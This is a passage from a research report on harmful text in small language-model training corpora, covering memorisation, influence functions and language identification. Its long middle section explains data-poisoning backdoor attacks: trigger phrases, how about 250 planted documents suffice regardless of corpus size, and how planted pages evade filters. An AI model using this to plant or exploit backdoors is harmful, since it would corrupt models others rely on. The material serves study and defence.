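Several of the same researchers followed this up in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced the rewritten texts and refusals. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest models started with safe text and were given the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of their training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports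 something similar for text about AI itself, where adding descriptions of well-behaved systems helped more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

Most of these results compare deleting harmful text with replacing it with something better, so they don't support leaving it alone, although people sometimes cite them for that. Only the comparison between 38.8% and 43.8% involves raw harmful text, and keeping only the safest documents probably changed the corpus in other ways too.

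*Deep Ignorance (2025)* suggests that the results are mixed because filtering can prevent behaviour that depends on precise knowledge, such as scientific information, but not behaviour that only requires a certain style of response, such as abuse. In its tests, a model trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to corrupt with further training, and it was particularly vulnerable to prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour. This explanation may be right about deliberate attacks, but it is harder to reconcile with the large drop in toxic output that Longpre and colleagues found when nobody was trying to corrupt the model.

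Dangerous knowledge can be hard to filter out. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a world of drugs and their effects, then trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens describing it. That corpus is unusually close in size to those this report covers. They removed every statement of how to cause a given harm but kept warnings about side effects, and the models could still infer from the warnings how to cause the harm. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the models gave harmful advice up to 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated the harmful advice, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

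### Harmful text at the end of training

A small corpus is often the last text a model trains on, so experiments on late training may be a better guide for small projects than experiments on whole corpora. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained three existing models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 harmless conversations. They then repeated the training with 66 to 97 unsafe examples mixed in, such as a guide to persuading people that the Rwandan genocide never happened.

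The experiment used three sets of unsafe examples, and GPT-4o judged how the models answered harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst rating rose by 4 to 24 percentage points in all nine comparisons, even though less than 1% of the training examples were unsafe.

The smaller increases may be noise. In one test, the largest model gave such answers 60% of the time after training on the unsafe examples. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that one detector ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model, the figure rose to 74%, which is hard to explain except by chance. Still, the rate increased in all nine cases, which is difficult to dismiss as noise. The models saw each example five times, and the examples showed an assistant doing what it shouldn't, so a similar share of abusive web pages would probably have less effect.

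Late exposure to harmful material can also help a model keep refusing harmful requests, if the material comes with criticism. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained model a final 500 million tokens before post-training, about as much as a small corpus holds. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. After the same instruction training, both refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy given web text and by 24.0 in the other.

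This worked only when the critiques came last, and the effect almost disappeared when the final text was only a few ten-thousandths the size of the earlier training data. A corpus of a few gigabytes is about that small compared with the trillions of tokens a model may already have trained on.

Later training can also undo the benefits of filtering. In *No Safe Dose (2026)*, a study of image generators, further training on only safe pictures made every model produce more unsafe ones, including those originally trained on the cleanest data.

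### Removing it early or correcting it later

Large developers often filter harmful text from the corpus and also train for safety afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes removing sexual content from the corpus, then training a second model specifically for safety and combining its behaviour with that of the main model. A developer that does this much post-training can tolerate some harmful text in the corpus, and may even benefit from it.

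A small project that will do little post-training should remove harmful text from its corpus. The advantage that Li, Chen and colleagues found in keeping it depends entirely on correcting the model afterwards. Without correction, their 4chan model was about 50% more toxic than the cleaner one on RealToxicityPrompts. A few sentences of instruction reversed this, but an instruction protects only the people who use it, and small projects often publish a base model for others to build on. An instruction also doesn't help with a model like DanT5, which learned to fill gaps in text and wasn't trained to follow instructions.

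There is also no evidence that exposure to harmful text helps in a corpus of a few gigabytes. The 4chan experiment used at least 20 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times as many as such a corpus contains, and the 10% share of 4chan text alone came to about 2 billion tokens. The experiments by Maini, Sam and their colleagues were even larger.

Corpus builders should remove text that is itself abusive but, where possible, keep news reports, history and arguments about racism. These may teach a model to recognise abuse without training it as much to produce it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments separated the two kinds of text. Automatic filters often confuse abusive text with text that discusses abuse.

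A third option is to rewrite documents that contain something useful. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini to remove the abuse from 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages while keeping any facts. Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and trained GPT2-XL further on the result. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation then fell from 42% to 18%. Rewriting text in a small language requires a model that already writes the language well and someone to check its output.

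Projects that start from an existing large model have even less reason to keep harmful text in their small corpus. The large model was trained on a great deal of abusive text from the web, so it probably already has any benefit that comes from exposure.

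## Why one bad document weighs more in a small corpus

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize its average prediction error over the corpus, so each document counts for less when there are more of them. This supports Ciosici and Derczynski's claim that each unwanted item does more damage in a small corpus, but it doesn't show that a small crawl does more harm as a whole.

Two imaginary corpora make the sums easier. In both, every document has 500 tokens at five bytes each.

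| | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.5 GB | 2.5 TB |
| Tokens | 500 million | 500 billion |
| Documents | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Weight of one document | one millionth | one billionth |
| Weight of a website with 20,000 pages | 2% | 0.002% |
| Harmful documents, if 5% are harmful | 50,000 | 50 million |
| Combined weight of the harmful documents | 5% | 5% |

### From weight to effect

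For a corpus of N documents, z₁ to z_N, training tries to minimise

(1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss, or prediction error, on document z. Each document therefore has a weight of 1/N. Real training programs usually average over tokens, so longer documents count for more, but here all the documents have the same length.

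A document's weight in the average is not yet its effect on the model. To find the effect exactly, a developer would have to train a second model without the document and compare the two. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an old statistical shortcut that estimates the difference without retraining:

θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

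- θ̂ is the set of parameters after training on the whole corpus, and θ̂₋z is the set after training on everything except z.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction around θ̂.
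- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. It makes the shift large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and small where moving would spoil the model's predictions of many other documents.

The sign is positive because training had been lowering the loss on z. Removing z moves the parameters towards values that predict it less well.

H is an average over the corpus, so it doesn't grow as the corpus does. If both imaginary corpora come from the same web, H and the gradient should be similar in each, and only 1/N differs much. Removing one document from the small corpus then shifts the parameters a thousand times further than removing it from the large one.

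A document's influence also depends on its content. Koh and Liang analyzed a simple classifier and found that training examples had more influence when the classifier predicted them badly, and when they pushed the parameters in a direction where the rest of the data offered little resistance. A page of abuse among a million pages of parliamentary records might therefore change a model more than another page of records would.

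### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss and that the loss surface is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Both are true of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. When Koh and Liang removed handwritten digits from such a classifier's training data, one image at a time, and retrained it, the changes closely matched the formula's predictions.

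Neither assumption holds for a large language model. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different sets of parameters can fit the corpus about equally well. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the formula's errors in neural networks to five causes. Three accounted for most of the error:

- Retraining starts from random parameters and may end at a different solution, while the formula only looks near the existing one.
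- To make H invertible, researchers add a term that holds the parameters close to their current values.
- The original model hadn't finished training, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.

The other two causes, treating the change as linear and inverting H only approximately, mattered much less. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula instead estimates fairly well how an already trained model would change if it lost one document while its other predictions stayed close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this interpretation to apply the method to language models.

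Two training runs on the same corpus also produce different models, because they start from different random parameters and process the documents in a different order. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that this noise often hides the influence of a single example. According to Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. So one ordinary document weighs a thousand times more in the small corpus, but its effect may be too small to detect in either corpus.

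In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, a range that includes small corpora. They removed every sentence that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact, then trained a second model to confirm that the first had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. They then checked whether three versions of the influence function identified the removed sentences. On average, the sentences with high scores were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. The scores are useful for finding candidate documents, but much less reliable for measuring one document's effect on the model.

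### Measuring the value of one example

Some direct evidence suggests that a single example matters less as the dataset grows. In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They measured how much adding each of 1,000 reviews changed the classifier's error, using training sets of 100 to 1,000 reviews. Single results were very noisy, so they averaged 1,000 results at each size.

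The average contribution of a review closely followed c/k^α, where k is the size of the training set and c and α are constants for that review. If α is 1, the contribution falls in proportion to 1/k, like the weight in the average. Most values of α were between 1 and 1.5, so contributions usually fell somewhat faster than 1/k. This makes sense because a classifier's error tends to flatten out as the dataset grows. If the error falls as b/k^λ, one more example reduces it by about bλ/k^(λ+1), where the exponent λ+1 is greater than 1.

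If α were also between 1 and 1.5 for the imaginary corpora, one document would contribute 1,000 to 32,000 times less in the large one than in the small one. That is conjecture, because it extrapolates a pattern found in small classifiers across a millionfold increase in size. Covert and colleagues also measured overall error, which a document could stop affecting long before it stopped affecting how a model completes one particular sentence.

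### The same web at two sizes

Suppose both corpora are random samples of the same web, and 5% of that web is harmful. Each harmful document weighs more in the small corpus, but there are fewer of them, so their combined weight is 5% in both.

The influence formula gives the same answer. When the shifts from all the harmful documents are added up, N cancels, leaving the documents' share of the corpus multiplied by their average push. This sum is only approximate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that the formula can be well off when a large group of examples is removed at once. But the same share is removed from both corpora, so the error should be similar.

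On average, then, a developer who draws a smaller random sample shouldn't expect a more abusive model. The large corpus may even teach a wider range of abuse, since it contains 50 million examples, though that is a guess. This reasoning applies to behaviour that depends on the proportion of bad documents in the corpus. It doesn't apply to documents that an attacker plants to teach a model a hidden response, because roughly the same number can be enough in corpora of very different sizes.

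Corpus size changes the average effect only if the two corpora aren't both random samples, or if the developer trains on them differently. Chance in sampling can also make an individual small corpus much better or worse than average.

### One website can dominate

The website in the table makes up 2% of the small corpus only if that corpus contains the whole site. A random sample of one in a thousand documents from the large corpus would include about 20 of the site's 20,000 pages, so the site's share would stay at 0.002%. A site can make up a large share of a small corpus when the corpus contains everything available in a language or on a subject.

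This is common in smaller languages. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that medium and large collections draw on many different sites, with no clear majority source, while Wikipedia is usually the most common source in the smaller collections. Some languages also get a significant share of their text from a few news sites, such as Voice of America's regional services.

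When Bibles or encyclopaedias dominate a small corpus, the problem is mostly narrow style and subject, because they contain little modern abuse. But a hateful forum can dominate a small corpus in the same way. To make up even 2% of the large corpus, it would need 20 million pages.

A source's effect can be out of proportion to its share of the corpus. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a 1.25-billion-word Pashto corpus in which radio news supplies 35.6% of the documents and Wikipedia 0.7%. The researchers briefly trained an existing multilingual model on the corpus, leaving out one source at a time, and tested how well it recognised the names of people and places. The score fell from about 20% to 13.0% without the radio news, and to 10.3% without Wikipedia. Wikipedia had the larger effect with about a fiftieth as many documents, presumably because it is full of names. A small, concentrated source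 of abuse could be just as influential, but the experiment didn't test that.

A dominant source is at least easy to find. Anyone can count the pages from each site and read a sample from the largest.

### The luck of the draw

Small samples vary more by chance. If a developer draws N documents independently from a web where a share p is harmful, the harmful share of the sample has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 5%, the standard deviation is 0.02 percentage points in the small corpus and 0.0007 percentage points in the large one. Both are negligible, because even a million documents is a very large sample.

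But documents arrive in groups, since a crawler that finds one page of a forum usually finds many more. Suppose both corpora consist of whole websites of 20,000 pages, and each site has a one in twenty chance of being entirely harmful. The small corpus then has only 50 sites, and the standard deviation of its harmful share rises to 3.1 percentage points. There is an 8% chance that it contains no harmful text and a 10% chance that at least a tenth of it is harmful. The large corpus has 50,000 sites, so its standard deviation is only 0.1 points.

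Real corpora lie between these extremes. Chance doesn't raise the average amount of harmful text, but it makes an average from somebody else's audit a poor guide to one small corpus, so the makers of a small corpus need to check it themselves.

### Ten passes over the same text

A model trained on the small corpus for ten epochs, the number used for DanT5, processes 10 million documents, counting repeats. Each document appears 10 times, so its share is still one millionth.

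Repetition therefore leaves the balance between good and bad text unchanged, but it gives the model more chances to learn the exact wording of every document, including the bad ones.

Including a document ten times in a corpus of a million raises its share of training tenfold, whereas training for ten epochs repeats every document equally and leaves its share unchanged. Most research on memorisation has studied copies within a corpus, so its results don't carry over directly to epochs.

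### How copying rises with repetition

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models given the beginning of a passage from their training corpus would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. The models had trained on the Pile, where the passages occurred between two and about 900 times. They rarely completed a passage that had only a few copies. Beyond that, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in copies.

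Larger models also memorized more. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages they completed by 19 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which was trained on other text, to see how many passages a model could complete without training on them. It completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often models reproduced training text when given no prompt. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. In a model with 117 million parameters, doubling the number of training epochs roughly tripled the copying, however many copies a passage had. If that pattern continued, ten epochs would produce about 38 times as much copying as one,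 a far smaller increase than the one from ten copies.

In more recent experiments, researchers plant passages in the training data to separate the effect of repetition from other reasons a text might be easy to remember. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) added excerpts from old books to a corpus of about 103 billion tokens, repeating them between 1 and 128 times. They trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested ten places in each excerpt, counting a 32-token continuation as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%. Even by this generous standard, only about 1% of the places tested were extractable, and the models copied little at low repetition.

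They also trained a model to fill in the missing middle of each excerpt, with the gap in a different place each time the excerpt was repeated. It memorised less than the ordinary model at first, but more on short passages at the highest repetition. DanT5 was also trained with different gaps on each pass, which may have slowed its memorisation, though its training method differed.

The best evidence from a Danish corpus comes from *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), which studied a 7-billion-parameter English model after further training on 30 billion tokens. Two thirds of those tokens came from a 6.8-billion-token version of Danish Dynaword, so the training went through the Danish text about three times. With no prompt, 11% of the model's outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from Dynaword, compared with 0.4% when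 the prompts were everyday Danish sentences.

Most of the long matches between unprompted output and the corpus were formulaic notices in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers. But 4.6% of the unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in the corpus. The model may not have memorised all of these passages. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, notes that when a model appears to have memorised something after a single exposure, it is often reconstructing a template or a common pattern.

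For the original English model, the figure for passages that occurred only once was 6.6%, even though its corpus was about 68 times larger. This is consistent with the arithmetic because the figures give the share of outputs that contain copied text. In the larger corpus, that copying is spread over far more documents, so any one of them is less likely to appear.

### What deduplication can and can't do

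Removing copies is the obvious remedy. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, which its makers had already tried to deduplicate. Near-copies made up 3.04% of C4's documents and 13.63% of a news corpus, but only 0.39% of English Wikipedia. A model trained on more thoroughly deduplicated data produced about a tenth as much memorised text and predicted new text at least as well. Kandpal and colleagues found a twentyfold reduction, but they tested the same models with a different measure, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

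Random sampling also removes copies. If the small corpus is a random thousandth of the large one, a passage with a thousand copies in the large corpus will have about one in the small corpus. A model that trains for ten epochs on the small corpus will train on that passage about ten times, compared with a thousand times for a model that trains for one epoch on the large corpus. If a document that occurs only once in the large corpus is included in the sample, the small model will train on it ten times and the large model once. A small random sample is therefore less likely to produce a model that reproduces widely copied spam, and more likely to produce one that reproduces something from a single page.

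Deduplication can't prevent that, because it leaves one copy of each document, which the training program repeats on every pass. The remaining options are to use fewer epochs, train a smaller model or remove the sensitive text.

### Testing dilution directly

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted the same texts in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The texts included book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each inserted between 1 and 256 times. All the inserted copies together came to about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. On nearly every test, the model trained on the larger corpus needed more copies of a text to memorise it equally well.

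This is the closest thing to a direct test of Ciosici and Derczynski's claim about single items, and it supports the claim. Its larger corpus is the same size as the large one in the table, but its smaller corpus is 200 times the size of the table's small one. The effect probably has the same direction in smaller corpora, but its size there is unknown.

Wei and colleagues also found that timing mattered. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained on them throughout. Forgetting doesn't help a developer who trains for ten epochs, because every document appears again in the final tenth of training. The same concern applies when a small corpus is used for the last stage of training a large model.

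A model can also memorise a larger share of a small corpus. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which can only be memorised, and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised details until they reached this capacity, then relied more on general patterns.

At that rate, a model with 770 million parameters, like the larger DanT5, could store about 2.8 billion bits. That is 5.5 bits for every token of the small corpus and 0.0055 for every token of the large one. A good model needs just under 4 bits to specify the next token of ordinary web text, so a model of DanT5's size could in principle store the entire small corpus. Ten epochs don't seem to be enough for it to do so, judging by DanT5's loss curves.

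Small corpora are usually used to train small models, which offsets some of the risk. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) planted test questions in training corpora and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on similar unseen questions. The gap showed no clear trend as the model and corpus grew together. A single exposure could still raise accuracy on the planted questions by as much as three percentage points.

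### Personal data and abuse

Exact copying does the most harm when the wording itself is sensitive, as with a phone number or an address. Wei and colleagues planted biographies in the training data and asked their models to supply missing details. With 16 copies in the 100-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model was right almost every time if the question included most of the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. The details also leaked when each copy was worded differently, and ordinary deduplication would miss such copies.

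Training a model for ten epochs on a small corpus would repeat each biography ten times, with far less other text in between than in a large crawl. The risk to someone whose details appear on one page is therefore probably higher than in a large crawl, at least for models of similar size. None of these experiments measured that risk in a corpus this small. Choosing sources by hand doesn't remove it, since a curated corpus can contain court records or old letters, and its makers are just as likely to train on it repeatedly.

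The case is weaker for abuse. A model can insult people without copying a sentence from its corpus, and how often it does so should depend mainly on the share of abuse in the training text, which repeating the corpus doesn't change. Memorisation adds the narrower danger that the model will repeat a particular libel or a slogan copied across many pages. The memorisation experiments counted copied words and didn't measure toxicity, so it is still conjecture that ten epochs make a model more abusive in general.

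## When the number of bad documents matters more than their share

An attacker can plant documents on the web to teach a model a hidden fault that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Diluting these documents with clean text seems to do very little. In the main experiment, about 250 of them worked as well in a corpus of 260 billion tokens as in one of 12 billion. If the same is true of small corpora, Ciosici and Derczynski's third step is wrong for this kind of document, because a planted page would do no more damage in a small corpus than in a large one.

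### The same 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus and trained every combination from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

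The fault was harmless and easy to measure. A model that learned it would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 documents, models of every size easily passed that threshold, though the documents made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, no model reliably learned the fault.

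The effect differed somewhat between model sizes. Charts from Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn something, which could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily. Model size can't fully explain the result, though, because models of the same size learned the fault after a similar number of planted documents whether they were trained on half or double the usual amount of text. But this comparison covers only a fourfold difference in corpus size.

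### Changing the share directly

In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. This time the fault was switching from English to German. Reaching the same number of planted documents takes fifty times as much training text at a share of 0.1% as at 5%. The extra clean text made little difference, since success was about the same at every share for a given number of planted documents.

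Fine-tuning gave the same pattern over a wider range of dataset sizes. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples mixed with planted ones that taught it to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the number of planted examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would require only three or four more. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but in any of them the number needed would have to stay nearly constant as the dataset grows.

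Without the trigger, the models behaved normally. A faulty version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

Later training on clean text slowly weakened the fault in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and almost eliminated it in Llama after enough fine-tuning. Examples that directly corrected the fault worked much faster. About 100 of them cut the success rate below 30% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, though a developer who doesn't know what the fault is would have trouble writing such examples.

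### Why dilution might not work on a trigger

The likely explanation is that clean text contains no examples of a rare trigger followed by something ordinary. Suppose 250 planted documents contain a phrase followed by the fault, and c clean documents contain the same phrase followed by something ordinary. A model that has learned these proportions will produce the fault 250/(250 + c) of the time after seeing the phrase. The table applies this formula to the imaginary corpora of the previous section.

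| How often the trigger appears in clean text | Small corpus (1 million documents) | Large corpus (1 billion documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| In one document in 1,000 | 20% | 0.025% |

If a phrase appears only in bad documents, no clean examples counteract what the model learns about it, so the effect depends on the number of bad documents and not on the size of the corpus. General tone is the opposite case. Almost every clean document is an example of how people ordinarily write, so the number of clean examples grows with the corpus, and the amount of abuse a model produces depends on the share of abuse in its training text.

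This arithmetic leaves out how many examples a model needs before it learns anything, which is presumably why 100 documents failed. It can be reconciled with the rule that one document's weight is 1/N, because a training program updates the parameters after each small batch of text. A planted document therefore changes them about as much in a large corpus as in a small one. A large corpus has more clean text to undo the change, but text that never contains the trigger does this slowly.

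Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. A reader proposed it in a comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post about a different attack, which aimed to make a model generally fonder of a person, country or religion. In *Phantom Transfer*, the paper on that attack, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that its success depended on the share of planted examples, not their number. Planting 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as planting 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The explanation predicts this for a broad change in behaviour, since all the clean examples work against such a change.

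*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied how corrupted text affects a model's predictions of clean text when no trigger is involved. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, followed Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This result also fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence because the models compared were trained on the same amount of text, so the number of corrupted documents rose along with their share.

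### Where the share still matters

The best evidence on both sides comes from models that summarize computer code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned three of these models on datasets of different sizes. When 0.01% of the examples were planted, the fault never appeared with a dataset of 10,000 examples, which had one planted example. It appeared often in two of the three models with 200,000 examples, 20 of them planted. The share was the same, so the count must have made the difference.

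They then kept the number of planted examples at 20 and enlarged the dataset. With the simplest trigger, the same two models produced the fault more than 60% of the time when trained on sets of up to 300,000 examples, but less than 3% of the time when trained on the full set of 454,451. Adding enough clean text did therefore suppress the fault, at least with so few planted examples. The third model never learned the fault from 20 examples in any dataset of 100,000 or more.

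Wang and colleagues also found that triggers containing rarer words tended to work better, as we would expect if competition from clean text matters. The correlation was weak to moderate, and in one model it could easily have been due to chance.

The number of bad documents needed also depends on the fault they cause, so 250 is not a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour and found that 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens had only a faint effect.

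A theoretical result suggests that the share always matters to some degree. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a classifier with a single artificial neuron and calculated how much stronger a trigger must be as the planted share, π, shrinks. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the classifier can only reweight fixed features of its input, but only as π^(−1/4) if it learns its own features, as language models do. Cutting the share a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. A language model is far more complicated than one neuron, but a weak dependence on the share fits the experiments better than no dependence.

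### When clean text strengthens the fault

Adding clean text can make a planted fault worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on planted examples that paired a trigger with a fault. These examples had little or no effect by themselves. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task, without the trigger, the models learned the fault and showed it mainly when the trigger was present.

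In one test, researchers measured how often a model gave harmful or hostile answers to general questions when the trigger was present. The rate was 4.3% before any training and 6.7% after training on planted examples alone. When the researchers replaced four fifths of the planted examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, the model cannot learn which of them goes with the fault. Once it also trains on the same task without the trigger, it can link the fault to the trigger. Unrelated clean text had a weaker effect or none, and a minimum number of planted examples was still necessary.

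The experiments didn't cover pretraining, and most of a web corpus would look nothing like the planted documents, so the effect may rarely happen by accident. It still matters for checking a corpus, because a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch of documents and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch will be harmless in the full corpus.

### What this means for a small corpus

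The smallest corpus that Souly and colleagues used had 6 billion tokens, six to twelve times as many as the corpora Ciosici and Derczynski had in mind. If the pattern holds at smaller sizes, 250 planted documents should do about as much harm in a small corpus as in a large one, because the extra text in a large corpus doesn't meaningfully dilute their effect.

The number of planted documents that end up in a corpus depends on how its makers collect it. An attacker would have to plant about 250,000 documents to get 250 into a random one-thousandth of the web. But a corpus that includes everything available in a small language would pick up every page planted in that language, so planting 250 would be enough. Automatic filters are unlikely to catch them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that planted text did not seem to lower a page's quality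 scores from standard web filters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a widely used defence missed every planted example when such examples made up a very small share of the data.

Planted documents are much easier to find in a small corpus. If people read 10,000 documents chosen at random from the imaginary small corpus, the chance that they see at least one of the 250 planted documents is 1 − 0.99975^10,000, or about 92%. In the large corpus it is 0.25%. They would still have to recognise the document as suspicious, and some planted text looks ordinary. Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the corpus and the finished model after the attacker has chosen what to plant. This advantage is greatest when the corpus is small enough to search thoroughly.

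The same reasoning may apply to harmful text that nobody planted. If a corpus mentions a village or a minor politician on only a few dozen pages, most of them from one hostile forum, it contains little other text about that subject to counter them. A model trained on it could then be civil in general but abusive about that subject. This is conjecture, but the problem seems more likely in a small corpus, where many subjects appear in only a few sources.

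### Whether repeated epochs lower the number

If ten passes over one planted document had the same effect as one pass over ten different documents, 25 planted documents would be enough to plant a fault in a model trained for ten epochs, as DanT5 was. Nobody seems to have tested this in pretraining, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments with Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo used a single epoch.

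Other fine-tuning experiments suggest that repetition helps an attacker, but not reliably. When Wang and colleagues planted five examples in a set of 10,000, two of their three models showed almost no sign of the fault in the first three epochs, but more later. In the third model, the success rate of the simplest trigger fell from over 90% after the fourth epoch to about 25% after the tenth. Wang and colleagues think this model had begun to memorise the planted examples whole and no longer responded to the trigger in new contexts. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied preference training from one to five epochs and found that more epochs generally strengthened the planted effect, but only slightly and unevenly. Clarke and colleagues trained one model on the same planted examples for about 20 times as long, without adding clean ones, and it still didn't learn the fault.

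Training for ten epochs probably lowers the number of planted documents needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because ten copies of one document are less varied than ten different documents. Even a modest reduction would make each planted document more dangerous in a small corpus repeated over several epochs than in a large one used once.

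## Why crawled text in smaller languages is worse to begin with

Most corpora of a few gigabytes are small because people have put little text in the language online. That scarcity also makes the corpora dirtier. Software has to find the few pages in that language among billions, so even a tiny error rate can bring in more wrong pages than right ones. These errors raise the share of bad text in the corpus, as Ciosici and Derczynski's fourth step requires, whereas the extra weight of each document does not. Most of the bad text added this way is noise, not abuse.

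### Finding a rare language

For any one language, the precision of language identification software is the share of the pages it assigns to that language that are really written in it. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give a formula for this, which Penedo and colleagues also use:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

- x is the language's share of all pages on the web.
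- r is the share of its pages that the software finds.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of all other pages that the software assigns to the language by mistake.

Suppose one page in 100,000 is in the language (x = 0.00001), and the software finds 95% of those pages (r = 0.95) but wrongly labels one in 1,000 of the other pages as being in the language (f = 0.001). From a crawl of 10 billion pages, it will collect 95,000 pages in the language and about 10 million that aren't, so about 0.9% of the collection is in the right language. If it mislabels only one in 100,000 of the other pages (f = 0.00001), it collects about 100,000 wrong pages, and the share in the right language rises to about 49%. Reaching 90% would take a false positive rate of about one in a million.

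The same software does far better with a common language:

| Language's share of the web | Precision if f = 0.001 | Precision if f = 0.00001 |
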